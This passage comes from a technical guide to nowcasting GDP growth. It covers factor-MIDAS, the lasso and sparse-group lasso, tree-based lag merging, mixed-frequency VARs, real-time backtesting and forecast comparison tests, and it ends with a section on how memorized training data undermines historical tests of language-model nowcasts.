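| Relative RMSE | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

For this target, most of the equation's improvement comes from the monthly series. In week 8, the equation has four weeks of the current year's index but no monthly figure, and it is barely better than the historical mean. January's electricity sales arrive in week 9, February's in week 13 and March's in week 17, and each release lowers the error noticeably. New weekly values between those dates lower it by about 0.01 at most.

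Electricity sales were also the best single predictor, which makes sense because they are part of energy use. Adding the weekly and quarterly data gave the lowest error at every date. Garrón and Ramos report an advantage of about 10% over the monthly equation by the end of the year, but the gains they report over the historical mean, about 35% and 36%, suggest that it was smaller. The results vary widely by state. In week 48, the full equation's relative RMSE was below 0.39 in the best tenth of states and above 1.03 in the worst tenth.

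When the test was extended to 2019–2021 to cover the pandemic, equations with personal income did much worse than the historical mean, probably because government payments raised incomes while energy use was falling. Equations with the weekly index had the lowest errors, and their gains were larger than in 2009–2018. The weekly index had the same advantage in this crisis as the weekly factors had for world growth.

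A dynamic factor model builds the index from weekly, monthly and quarterly series, and the index comes out about a month late. Some of its value may therefore come from the monthly data.

### Which weekly series to add

Weekly data help a nowcast only if they are published early. *Tracking the economy at high frequency* combines weekly trade data for Ecuador with monthly and quarterly series, but the authorities publish the weekly figures only once a month, with a lag of about 45 days. The figures show more precisely when imports fell in past crises, but anything they would add to a nowcast could come sooner from a monthly survey.

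A series that is published early can also mislead. Private credit in Ecuador kept growing in 2020, partly because banks let customers postpone repayments, while national sales fell by nearly 40% at the worst point of the lockdown. In the 2015–16 recession, credit, deposits and sales had all fallen together. In an equation fitted to that recession, the credit growth of 2020 would have raised the estimate of economic growth.

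Some weekly series need only one coefficient. *Sparse Tree-Based Aggregation for Time Series Regressions* tests this on US growth with StarTime, a method that gives neighbouring lags the same coefficient unless the data support separate ones. With estimation windows of 66 quarters, StarTime reduced the 12 weekly values of the Chicago Fed's financial conditions index to a single quarterly average in 91% of the nowcasting windows. Financial conditions seem to affect growth through their level over the whole quarter, so a plain average is enough.

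For monthly payrolls and industrial production, StarTime always kept the first month of the quarter but often dropped the later ones. Its developers say this is because early data set the course of the quarter. A simpler explanation is that growth in month 1 counts most towards the quarter's growth, as the 1-2-3-2-1 weights of the bridge equation show.

StarTime's accuracy follows the pattern of the other tests. With a small set of two weekly and eight monthly series, its MSE for US growth was 86% below that of an AR model in 2020–21 and about 40% below it in the other test quarters. This comparison favors StarTime, because the AR model uses no data from the current quarter while StarTime uses the whole quarter's data with no publication lags. Even so, no model was reliably the best in formal tests, either in the full sample or outside the pandemic.

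A forecaster starting from the seven-coefficient equation can choose one weekly activity series that comes out within about ten days, has a history that includes at least one recession, and measures something that will still move with output in the next recession. If only a financial series meets the first two conditions, its quarterly average is a reasonable substitute. It also helps to estimate the equation each week without the weekly terms. In the invented quarter, the weekly index lowers the estimate from 0.565% to 0.26%, and the forecaster can look for a reason, such as a strike or a holiday, before accepting the lower figure.

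## Handling many indicators

The equation for the invented quarter has one monthly indicator, one weekly indicator and seven coefficients. Most forecasters have far more data. With 20 monthly series and 10 weekly series, a separate coefficient for every value in the quarter makes 20 × 3 + 10 × 13 = 190 coefficients, plus a constant and an AR term. Twenty years of data contain only 80 quarters, so least squares has infinitely many solutions, all of which fit every past quarter exactly.

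Averaging each series over the quarter still leaves 32 coefficients. By the formula in the section on lag weights, estimating them adds 68% to the squared error in a new quarter. In the 80 quarters used for estimation, the expected squared error is instead 1 − 32/80 = 60% of its true value. If the equation's typical error is 0.30 points, the RMSE is about 0.23 on past data and 0.39 on new data. This is overfitting, which happens because the coefficients partly fit chance variation in the past quarters.

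Pooling 30 small models avoids the problem because each equation has few coefficients. The methods below instead keep all the series in one model and estimate less about each one.

### Factor-MIDAS

Most indicators rise and fall with the economy, so one or two common movements can replace the whole set. Marcellino and Schumacher's factor-MIDAS method, which they tested on German GDP, does this in two steps:

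1. Fill the ragged edge, standardise the monthly series and extract one or more factors, usually as principal components, the method behind the Dallas Fed's weekly index.
2. Use the factors as the indicators in a MIDAS regression.

With one monthly factor and one weekly factor, the GDP equation still has seven coefficients, whether the factors summarise 30 series or 300. The factor weights are also estimated, but from 240 months of data on every series instead of 80 quarters of GDP.

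Principal components are calculated without GDP, so the largest common movement among the indicators may not be the one that matters most for growth. Jardet and Meunier's monthly factor, for instance, mostly followed purchasing managers' indices because their dataset had so many of them. Discarding irrelevant series beforehand, as Ferrara and Simoni did with Google searches, reduces this problem. But an indicator that moves on its own still gets little weight, even if it tracks GDP closely.

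Keeping only the series with complete histories is also risky. In *High-Dimensional Conditionally Gaussian State Space Models with Missing Data*, Chan, Poon and Zhu (2023) extracted factors from 128 monthly US series and found that leaving out the incomplete ones could misrepresent how the factors move.

### The lasso

The lasso keeps the original series but makes large coefficients costly. It chooses the coefficients *b* that minimise

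average squared error + 2*λ* × (sum of the absolute values of the *b*s),

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. At *λ* = 0 this is least squares, and a high enough *λ* makes every coefficient zero. If the predictors are standardised and uncorrelated, the solution has a simple form. Each least-squares coefficient moves towards zero by *λ*, and any coefficient smaller than *λ* becomes exactly zero. With *λ* = 0.10, coefficients of 0.30, 0.12 and −0.05 become 0.20, 0.02 and 0.

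The lasso therefore selects and shrinks at the same time, but it suits MIDAS regressions badly because it ignores the fact that 13 of the predictors are neighbouring weeks of one series. Those weeks are so similar that the lasso may keep week 3 of one indicator and week 9 of another for no economic reason, and keep different weeks the next quarter.

### The sparse-group lasso and Legendre polynomials

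Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas solve this in two stages in *Machine Learning Time Series Regressions with an Application to Nowcasting*. They first make each indicator's lag weights follow a smooth curve built from Legendre polynomials. Let *u* run from 0 for the newest month towards 1 for the oldest. The first four polynomials are

1, 2*u* − 1, 6*u*² − 6*u* + 1 and 20*u*³ − 30*u*² + 12*u* − 1.

Weighting twelve months of an indicator by each of four polynomials gives four new series. One is the plain average of the months, another compares older months with newer ones, and the other two let the monthly weights follow a curve. With coefficients of 0.5 on the average, −0.3 on the comparison and zero on the other two, the weights fall in a straight line from 0.8 on the newest month to 0.25 on the oldest, before scaling. Thirty-four indicators then need 136 coefficients instead of 408.

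The sparse-group lasso then treats the four coefficients of each indicator as a group. Its penalty is

2*λ* × [*α* × (sum of all absolute values) + (1 − *α*) × (sum of the group lengths)],

where a group's length is the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients and *α* is between 0 and 1. The part with group lengths can remove a whole indicator. The part with absolute values can simplify the curve of an indicator that stays, for example by leaving only its average.

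The table shows this calculation for three invented indicators with three terms each, again assuming uncorrelated terms, with *λ* = 0.10 and *α* = 0.5.

| Indicator | Least squares | Lasso | Sparse-group lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.12, −0.05 | 0.20, 0.02, 0 | 0.20, 0.06, 0 |
| B | 0.09, 0.09, 0.09 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |
| C | 0.08, 0.06, −0.02 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The lasso drops Indicator B because none of its coefficients is large, but the sparse-group lasso narrowly keeps it because its three terms together are evidence that the indicator matters.

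Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas chose *λ* and *α* by splitting the past quarters into five consecutive blocks, leaving out one block at a time, and taking the values that gave the best predictions of the omitted blocks.

### US growth with 34 and 118 series

They then nowcast the advance estimate of US growth for the 62 quarters from early 2002 to mid-2017. Each nowcast used the data vintages of the time and an estimation window of 60 quarters. The smaller dataset contains 34 macroeconomic series from the New York Fed's dynamic factor nowcasting model. The larger one adds 8 financial series and 76 series measuring how much attention *Wall Street Journal* articles gave to particular topics. The table gives each method's RMSE divided by that of a simple AR model, whose RMSE was 2.06 points of annualised growth.

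| Method | 2 months before quarter's end | 1 month before | End of quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-group lasso, 34 series | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sparse-group lasso, 118 series | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Lasso with free lag weights, 118 series | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Principal components, 118 series | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| New York Fed's published nowcast | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

By the end of the quarter, the sparse-group lasso had about half the mean squared error of the AR model. Its lead over the New York Fed's nowcast was large only at two months before the quarter's end. The article calls the gain over the New York Fed from the 118 series significant at one month before the end, but the test statistic is 1.43, below the usual threshold of 1.96. At that date the median professional forecaster, at 0.64, was slightly more accurate than any of the models. The extra series helped mostly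 during the financial crisis, and they made the nowcast worse two months before the quarter's end.

The lasso with free lag weights was no better than the AR model, although it used the same 118 series. In Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas's simulations with 50 quarters of data, a plain lasso also did well when its lag weights followed a Legendre curve. Most of the benefit in short samples therefore seems to come from smoothing the lag weights, with a smaller gain from grouping the lags.

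### Combining factors with selection

A factor captures what many indicators have in common, and the lasso selects the few that matter individually. Beyhum and Striaukas combine the two in *Factor-augmented sparse MIDAS regressions with an application to nowcasting*. They apply Legendre weights to 76 monthly macroeconomic series and 36 weekly financial series, extract factors from the weighted monthly series, and put the factors and all the individual series into one regression. The sparse-group penalty applies to the individual series but not to the factors. At the end of a quarter, the equation covers six months of the monthly series and 26 weeks of the weekly series, a total of 1,392 values, which the Legendre terms reduce to 448.

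They estimated the first equation on data from 1984 to 2007 and nowcast the advance estimate from 2008 to mid-2022. The figures are RMSEs relative to an AR model with four lags.

| Method | 2008–2022, 2 months before | 1 month before | End of quarter | 2008–2019, 2 months before | 1 month before | End of quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors only | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
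| Sparse-group lasso only | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Both | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

The combination of factors and the sparse-group lasso was far better over the whole period, but the ten quarters after 2019 contain about 97% of the benchmark's squared error, and most of the advantage comes from the collapse and rebound of 2020. The factors may have helped then partly because almost every series moved together, which is the pattern a factor measures best. Up to 2019, the factors added nothing reliable to the sparse-group lasso, and a factor on its own was clearly worse.

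Beyhum and Striaukas also replaced their own factors with the Philadelphia Fed's Aruoba-Diebold-Scotti index. Their factors did better than the index at only two of the three dates over the whole period and at none of them up to 2019, although they conclude that their factors are better. A forecaster can therefore try a published index before building a factor, if the index's past vintages are available for the test.

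### Nineteen countries in one panel

Another way to estimate many coefficients is to use more observations of the target. *Nowcasting and aggregation* does this with a panel regression for the 19 countries that made up the euro area until 2022. The countries have the same coefficients on the indicators, so 19 growth rates per quarter help to estimate them, but each country has its own AR terms. The nowcast for the euro area is a weighted average of the country nowcasts.

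Sharing coefficients across countries reduces estimation error but introduces bias if the true coefficients differ. In the study's simulations with 10 countries, 35 periods and 50 predictors, separate regressions had a mean squared error 61% higher than the panel's when the true coefficients were identical and 15% lower when they differed widely.

For the actual euro area, the researchers used real-time vintages of 64 macroeconomic and financial series (57 monthly, three weekly and four daily) and daily measures of economic sentiment from about 2.5 million news articles. They selected and smoothed the predictors with the sparse-group lasso. The figures are RMSEs relative to a benchmark regression of the same type that uses only data for the euro area as a whole. The panel and the separate regressions weight countries by their shares of GDP.

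| Method | 2016–2022, 2 months before | 1 month before | End of quarter | 2016–2019, 2 months before | 1 month before | End of quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One regression, all countries' series added | 1.50 | 2.14 | 1.69 | 1.65 | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| Panel of 19 countries | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 1.79 | 1.59 | 1.86 |
| Separate regression for each country | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.04 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
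| Average of three models | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Adding every country's series to a single regression made the nowcasts less accurate in five of the six columns. The sparse-group lasso had many more predictors to choose from but no more quarters of data, so it made more mistakes.

The panel beat the benchmark only when the test period included the pandemic. The benchmark's RMSE at the end of the quarter was 0.18 for 2016–2019 and 3.37 for 2016–2022, so the results for the longer period almost entirely reflect 2020 and its aftermath. In the 16 quarters of 2016–2019, the panel's errors were up to 86% larger than the benchmark's, while separate regressions for each country beat the benchmark both one month before the end of the quarter and at its end.

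Averaging the estimates from a panel, the separate regressions and a smaller panel of the four largest economies beat the benchmark in every column. The average weights countries by how well their growth reproduces the euro area's. Removing the news data raised the average's errors by 1% to 7%.

### Merging neighbouring lags with a tree

Legendre polynomials assume that the weights change smoothly from one lag to the next. StarTime, the lag-merging method from *Sparse Tree-Based Aggregation for Time Series Regressions*, assumes instead that neighbouring lags often have the same weight.

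For a weekly indicator, the method arranges 12 weeks into three months and the months into one quarter, like the branches of a tree. Every week, month and quarter has its own number, and the coefficient on a week is the sum of the three numbers above it:

coefficient = week's number + month's number + quarter's number.

A lasso penalty sets most of these numbers to zero. If only the quarter's number (0.03) and the newest month's number (0.05) are nonzero, the newest four weeks each have a coefficient of 0.08 and the other eight have 0.03. This is a step function with two blocks that the forecaster didn't have to choose. If only the quarter's number is nonzero, the indicator enters as its quarterly average. A further penalty on the coefficients can remove lags. StarTime then re-estimates the merged equation by least squares to undo the shrinkage.

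The largest test used 5 daily, 3 weekly, 20 monthly and 2 quarterly series, including GDP growth. The daily series account for 300 of the 398 predictors because each has 60 lags. A smaller set of 2 weekly and 8 monthly series has 49 predictors, including past growth. The table gives the MSEs of nowcasts of US growth relative to a simple AR model. The models were estimated on windows of 105 quarters and tested on about 26 quarters, eight of them in 2020–21.

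| Method | Predictors | 2020–21 | Other quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarTime | 49 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| StarTime | 398 | 0.23 | 1.52 |
| Sparse-group lasso | 49 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Sparse-group lasso | 398 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Both methods did better with the smaller set in both periods. In ordinary quarters, StarTime with 398 predictors was less accurate than a forecast that growth would stay at last quarter's rate. This happened even though its developers had capped the number of distinct coefficients at 30% of the number of quarters. That cap is three times the limit of one coefficient per ten quarters suggested earlier.

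With the smaller set, StarTime averaged the three months of manufacturers' new orders in 96% of the windows and the three months of housing permits in 65%. Both series are erratic from month to month, so the average is a better signal than any single month.

### Stacking the quarter into one system

All the methods so far use a single equation, with GDP growth as the dependent variable. A mixed-frequency vector autoregression (VAR) has an equation for every series, and forecasters build it in two forms.

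The stacked form treats an indicator's value in each month or week of the quarter as a separate quarterly variable. With GDP growth *y* and one monthly indicator, the variables for quarter *t* are *y*ₜ and the indicator's values in months 1, 2 and 3. The model regresses each of these four variables on all four from the previous quarter, which takes 4 × 4 = 16 coefficients. For the dataset of 20 monthly and 10 weekly series, the model has 1 + 60 + 130 = 191 variables and 191² = 36,481 coefficients.

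Hecq, Ternes and Wilms (2022), in *Hierarchical Regularizers for Mixed-Frequency Vector Autoregressions*, handle many indicators with a lasso penalty that admits recent months before older ones. In the GDP equation, month 2 of the previous quarter can enter only if month 3 does, and month 1 only if month 2 does. The resulting pattern resembles a fading lag curve, but the penalty does not fix the curve's exact shape.

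The coefficients in a stacked VAR link each quarter only to the one before, so the current quarter's data affect the nowcast through the correlations between forecast errors. Suppose the model forecasts growth of 0.4% and an indicator reading of 0.2 for month 1, but the actual reading is 0.6. If a one-point surprise in month 1 has usually come with a 0.3-point surprise in growth, the nowcast rises to 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.52%. Hecq and colleagues estimate these correlations with a penalty too, and the months or weeks whose errors remain correlated with those of GDP are candidates for an early indicator.

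### An unobserved monthly or weekly GDP

The other form runs the whole model at the frequency of the fastest series. It assumes that GDP has an unobserved value in every month or week, and that these values must add up to the published quarterly figure. In a monthly model, this constraint is the bridge equation's 1-2-3-2-1 formula, applied to GDP growth in this quarter's three months and the last two months of the previous quarter.

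Forecasters usually estimate the model by simulation. *Simulation smoothing for nowcasting with large mixed-frequency VARs* (2019) explains that the procedure is the same as for an ordinary VAR, with one added step. The program draws a monthly path for GDP that is consistent with the data and the current coefficients, then draws new coefficients given that path, and repeats both steps thousands of times. The spread of the draws measures how uncertain the nowcast is.

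A small example shows how the constraint works. Suppose the VAR alone puts monthly GDP growth at 0.1% in all five months. The formula then implies quarterly growth of 0.3%, but the official figure is 0.5%. If the five estimates are equally uncertain and their errors are unrelated, the correction spreads the missing 0.2 points in proportion to the weights:

| Month | Weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
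| Month 2 of previous quarter | 1/3 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Month 3 of previous quarter | 2/3 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Month 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Month 2 | 2/3 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Month 3 | 1/3 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The corrected months give 0.5% for the quarter. The current quarter has no official figure yet, so its nowcast comes from the model's path for the three months.

Chan and colleagues estimate weekly US GDP this way from 16 weekly series, 5 monthly series and quarterly GDP. They can treat the constraint as exact or speed up the computation by allowing a tiny error. Allowing an error also lets a forecaster add outside information, such as a survey of professional forecasters, with a larger error.

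### What a system adds and what it costs

A system forecasts the indicators as well as GDP, so it fills the ragged edge by itself and can forecast several quarters ahead. It produces a monthly or weekly path for GDP and allows GDP to affect the indicators. It also suits researchers who want to know which series lead which. Hecq and colleagues point out that a single equation with current-quarter data can mislead about those relationships, though this matters less to a forecaster who needs only one growth rate.

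The main drawback of a weekly VAR is its number of coefficients. With the 31 series in the example, it has 992 coefficients with one lag and 12,524 with 13 lags. The equations for the weekly series have about 1,040 weeks of data, but there are only 80 published GDP figures. Forecasters therefore use Bayesian estimation, which pulls the coefficients towards values chosen in advance, often zero, much as the lasso does. A poor equation for one indicator can also distort the GDP nowcast. A MIDAS regression avoids this because it does not forecast the indicators.

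Computing time is a smaller problem than it was. Chan and colleagues estimated a VAR of 15 monthly and 5 quarterly series with five lags in 35 to 38 minutes on a desktop computer. Two older methods took 51 and 106 minutes.

Kuzin, Marcellino and Schumacher (2011), in *MIDAS vs. mixed-frequency VAR*, compared the two approaches on euro area growth using about 20 monthly indicators. MIDAS tended to be more accurate at horizons of up to four or five months, and the VAR at longer ones, up to nine months. They regard the methods as complements. A nowcast falls within the range where MIDAS did better, so accuracy for the current quarter alone is a weak reason to build a VAR. In Karlsson and colleagues' Swedish tests, the choice between MIDAS and a mixed-frequency VAR mattered much less than the choice of indicator.

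### Choosing a method and spotting overfitting

With fewer than about ten indicators, pooling small equations is enough. A factor suits dozens of series that measure roughly the same thing, such as surveys and production by industry, especially if the sample is short. The sparse-group lasso is better for a mixed set in which only a few series are likely to matter, and the US results suggest that 60 quarters can be enough for it. Using both the factor and the lasso is worthwhile for a forecaster who cares most about crises. A panel needs several comparable countries or regions. A system is useful when the forecaster also wants next year's growth or a monthly path for GDP.

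None of these methods makes it safe to add series without limit, as the results with 398 predictors and with all 19 countries' data show. A forecaster can look for overfitting in four places:

- **The size of the dataset.** If the nowcasts of past quarters improve when the forecaster removes half the series, the model had too many.
- **Calm quarters.** A large model that beats the AR model only in 2008–09 or 2020 and loses to it in other years is probably fitting noise most of the time.
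- **The selected series.** If the lasso keeps a different set of indicators each quarter while the nowcast barely moves, the series are close substitutes and the selection means little. If the nowcast moves too, the penalty is too weak.
- **Fake indicators.** The forecaster can add a few series of random numbers and estimate the model again. A model that gives them sizeable coefficients will do the same with irrelevant real series.

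## Testing the model before relying on it

The checks for overfitting depend on nowcasts of past quarters, and those are useful only if the model could have made them at the time. A forecaster gets them by replaying the past one date at a time:

1. Fix the dates. The end of weeks 2, 7 and 13 of every quarter from 2016 to 2025 gives 120 nowcasts.
2. For each date, rebuild the dataset as it stood that day, with the same gaps at the end.
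3. Using only that dataset, repeat every step that learns from data, including seasonal adjustment, the selection of series, factor weights, lag weights and coefficients.
4. Make the nowcast and store it.
5. Subtract the official figure, taking it from the same release every time.

Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong. A forecaster who picks the ten best indicators from the full sample and then tests them on quarters from 2016 onward has already used the test quarters to choose the indicators, even if the coefficients are estimated only on earlier data.

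In step 5, the first release suits a forecaster whose readers will compare the nowcast with the headline figure, while a later release is closer to what the economy did. The latest figures are a poor choice because statisticians have had years to revise the older quarters but only months to revise the recent ones. *MACROCAST* (2026), a study of a forecasting model for US monthly data, compares each forecast with the data published about six months after the target date. This avoids the noisy first releases but misses revisions made years later.

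### Expanding and rolling samples

An expanding sample starts at a fixed date and grows by a quarter at each step. A rolling sample keeps the same length by dropping its oldest quarter whenever it adds a new one. In Coverdale's test of US bridge equations, the expanding sample gave a slightly lower RMSE than a rolling sample of 40 quarters, but the equations adapted faster after 2020 with the rolling sample.

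By the formula in the section on lag weights, estimating five coefficients adds about 15% to the squared error with 40 quarters of data and 7% with 80. A short rolling sample is worth the extra error only if the link between the indicators and GDP has changed. It also eventually drops old crises, but the second quarter of 2020 will stay in a 40-quarter sample up to and including the nowcast for the second quarter of 2030.

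### Vintages and pseudo-real-time tests

The best way to rebuild an old dataset is to use its vintage, which contains only the data published at the time and so reproduces publication lags automatically. The St. Louis Fed's ALFRED archive stores past versions of US series. The Philadelphia Fed keeps a similar collection, which *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) uses because its monthly vintages preserve the advance, second and third estimates of GDP. The main drawback of vintages is short coverage. For example, the euro area GDP vintages in *Nowcasting and aggregation* start in January 2015.

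A pseudo-real-time test takes final data and deletes whatever was not yet published on each date. For surveys and financial prices, which change little after publication, this is nearly as good as using vintage data, but it is much less reliable for official activity data. Between 2000 and 2026, US agencies revised each payroll figure 12.9 times on average and each GDP figure 10.3 times, according to *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026).

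Those revisions can make a model look much more accurate than it was. In the invented example below, a model estimates growth as 0.2 + 0.5 × the indicator. Statisticians later revise the indicator heavily, using the same late survey returns they use for GDP.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator, first published | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | |
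| Indicator, final | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.0 | |
| GDP growth | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.8 | |
| Nowcast from first-published data | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Nowcast from final data | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.10 |
| Constant forecast of 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.37 |

The model's relative MSE against the constant forecast is 0.07 with final data, but 0.70 with the data the forecaster would have had at the time. Publication lags do not contribute to this gap, so a pseudo-real-time test would not reveal any of it.

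A forecaster should calculate each growth rate from a single data vintage. *Forecasting in the Fog* reports a 15.1-percentage-point revision to year-on-year GDP growth and links it to BEA's 2023 benchmark update. A genuine revision of that size is implausible. BEA changed the base year for prices in that update, so the figure probably comes from comparing levels in different base years.

Every vintage also mixes old figures that statisticians have revised many times with new ones they have not revised. The forecaster therefore estimates the regression mostly on revised figures but applies it to an unrevised one. If the archive goes back far enough, the forecaster can instead estimate the regression on first releases only, which improved Smith's British nowcasts.

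### Which benchmarks to use

An AR model, re-estimated on the same dates and vintages as the model under test, is the minimum benchmark. The historical mean is a useful second benchmark, because an AR model can forecast very badly after a crisis. If growth is −8% in one quarter, an AR model with a positive coefficient predicts another weak quarter just as growth rebounds. In calm years the AR model is much harder to beat, as Schumacher's euro area results showed.

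Survey forecasts are usually the hardest test, because economists can use any information, including other people's nowcasts. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Bloomberg's survey as its main benchmark. The survey collects about 80 estimates for the most closely followed US figures, and economists can revise theirs until the release. The final median is therefore a fair benchmark for a nowcast made on the last day, but not for one made in week 7.

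The forecaster should report errors separately for each week of the quarter. An average over all the weeks would hide, for example, that the weekly factors for world growth helped from month 2 but not in month 1. The forecaster should also score crisis and calm quarters separately, because the same factors made the nowcasts slightly worse in calm quarters. Hopp (2022), in *Benchmarking Econometric and Machine Learning Methodologies in Nowcasting*, tested twelve methods on US growth during the early 1980s recession, the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. A type of neural network and a Bayesian VAR did best, but all three periods were turbulent, so the ranking is weak evidence of which methods work best in ordinary quarters.

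### Is the better model really better?

Suppose a test covers 40 quarters, one of them a crisis like the second quarter of 2020. Model A misses by 0.3 points in every ordinary quarter and by 5.0 in the crisis, about as much as Coverdale's bridge equation did. Model B misses by 0.5 points in every ordinary quarter and by 3.0 in the crisis.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE, all 40 quarters | 0.84 | 0.68 |
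| RMSE, 39 ordinary quarters | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Mean absolute error, all 40 quarters | 0.42 | 0.56 |

Model B has a lower RMSE than Model A, although its error was larger in 39 of the 40 quarters. Model A has the lower mean absolute error, which doesn't square the errors.

The Diebold-Mariano test checks whether a gap in accuracy is larger than chance would produce. It takes the difference between the two models' squared errors in each quarter, then divides the average difference by its standard error. A value above about 2 or below about −2 counts as significant. Here A's squared error minus B's is −0.16 in each ordinary quarter and +16 in the crisis. The average is 0.244 and its standard error is 0.40, so the statistic is 0.61 and B's lead is not significant.

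A single huge quarter can't produce a significant result, because it raises the average and the standard error by about the same amount. The statistic is about 1 if one quarter accounts for the whole gap between the models, about √2 = 1.4 if two quarters contribute equally, and about 2 if four do. Testing Coverdale's bridge equation against an AR model gave a *p*-value of 0.17, which corresponds to a statistic of about 1.4. We would expect that value if the bridge equation's advantage came from about two quarters of 2020.

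In samples of fewer than about 50 quarters, the original test finds differences too often. The usual correction multiplies the statistic by

√[(*n* + 1 − 2*h* + *h*(*h* − 1)/*n*)/*n*],

where *n* is the number of test quarters and *h* is the forecast horizon, which is 1 for the current quarter. The forecaster then compares the result with a *t* distribution. With 40 quarters the factor is 0.99, so it rarely changes the verdict. An insignificant result doesn't prove that the models are equally good, since 40 quarters are too few to detect moderate differences. The test is also too cautious if the benchmark is a special case of the larger model, as an AR model is of a MIDAS regression with an AR term.

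The Diebold-Mariano test gives one result for the whole period, but the better model may change over time. Giacomini and Rossi's fluctuation test repeats the comparison in a moving window, for example of 12 quarters, and plots the results. Testing many windows requires a stricter threshold, about 3 instead of 2 for a 12-quarter window in a 40-quarter test. In the example, the plot would show Model A ahead until the crisis quarter entered the window, then Model B ahead until it left. The crisis quarter also inflates the measure of variability used for every window, so it makes sense to run the test both with and without that quarter.

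Finally, the forecaster checks for bias by regressing official growth on the past nowcasts. A reliable model should give a constant near 0 and a slope near 1. If the slope is 0.6, the nowcasts swing too widely. When they were one percentage point above their average, growth was typically only 0.6 points above its own average.

### What to do with the pandemic quarters

The pandemic also distorts estimation. Suppose an indicator averages zero, typically moves by 1, and falls to −10 in the quarter when GDP falls by 8%. In the other 79 quarters, a one-point rise in the indicator goes with 0.3 points of growth. Least squares weights each quarter by the square of the indicator, so (leaving the constant aside) the crisis quarter has a weight of 100 and the other 79 together have 79. The fitted slope is (79 × 0.3 + 100 × 0.8)/179 = 0.58, almost double the normal one. There are several ways to deal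 with this:

| Treatment | Slope in the example | Main argument for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the quarter as it is | 0.58 | The next collapse may look like the last | Exaggerates ordinary movements |
| Reduce the weight of large misses | 0.35 | No need to decide in advance which quarters are abnormal | Can weaken genuine turning points |
| Allow a larger error variance in 2020 | 0.31 | Preserves the evidence that huge errors can happen | Harder to estimate |
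| Drop the quarter, or give it its own dummy | 0.30 | Simple, and restores the normal relationship | The model has never seen a collapse |

The second row uses the Huber method, which gives full weight to misses below a threshold and gives larger ones a weight equal to the threshold divided by the miss. With a typical error of 0.30, the usual threshold is 0.40, so the crisis quarter, which is 4.5 points from the final line, has a weight of 0.09. The third row is based on the assumption that errors in that quarter were ten times their normal size, which gives it a weight of 0.01. Lenza and Primiceri proposed a version of this for VARs.

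If the equation has an AR term, the growth rate for the second quarter of 2020 is also a predictor for the third, so dropping only the second quarter does not remove its effect. Monthly data from the second quarter also enter the third-quarter estimate if the monthly window reaches back into the previous quarter. A forecaster who wants to remove the effect of the second to fourth quarters of 2020 therefore has to drop the first quarter of 2021 too.

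Zhao and colleagues tried two of these treatments in a regression that relates share prices to economic news. They kept 2020 with Huber weights, then dropped March to December 2020 as a check, and no model's score changed by more than 0.025. That is only mildly reassuring for GDP, because they dropped 120 of 2,163 announcements, while a GDP equation has about 80 observations and a single one can dominate the estimates.

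Dummies for the pandemic quarters are a sensible default when nowcasting ordinary quarters. The forecaster can also estimate the equation without the dummies and compare the two nowcasts. If they differ widely in a calm quarter, the 2020 data are driving the second estimate. The pandemic quarters belong in the test, with their own score, even if the forecaster dummies them out in estimation.

### Why past quarters can't test a language model

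A large language model can produce a nowcast from a written request. Its training text probably includes the published growth rates, so it may reproduce them even when it is given only the data available at the time. An accurate nowcast for a quarter in 2015 therefore doesn't show whether the model can estimate growth or has memorized the result.

Telling a language model to ignore later data doesn't remove them from the model. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) told OpenAI's GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked it whether growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later quarters within its training data, which ended in October 2023. For quarters after that, it was right 40% of the time. The 40% rests on only a few quarters, but 98.0% is far too accurate for a forecast made without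 later data.

The San Francisco Fed found the same pattern for inflation. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, compared GPT-4 Turbo's nowcasts with those of the Cleveland Fed:

| Period | How they collected the nowcasts | MSE relative to the Cleveland Fed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019–April 2023 | Afterwards, within the model's training period | 2.2 |
| May 2023–April 2024 | Afterwards, beyond the likely end of training | 12.8 |
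| May 2024–June 2025 | Live, every hour | 7.3 |

Of the forecasts requested as of May 2021, 17.5% put inflation a year later at 8.6%. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, and the actual figure was 8.5%.

Language models are also unreliable sources of old data. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 blended the first estimates of GDP with later revisions, even when they asked for only one of the two. The problem also affects ordinary nowcasting equations that use a language model to turn news into an indicator. A model trained after 2008 may rate a cheerful housing article from 2007 as negative, and the indicator will then seem to have predicted the crisis.

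### A live test of language models

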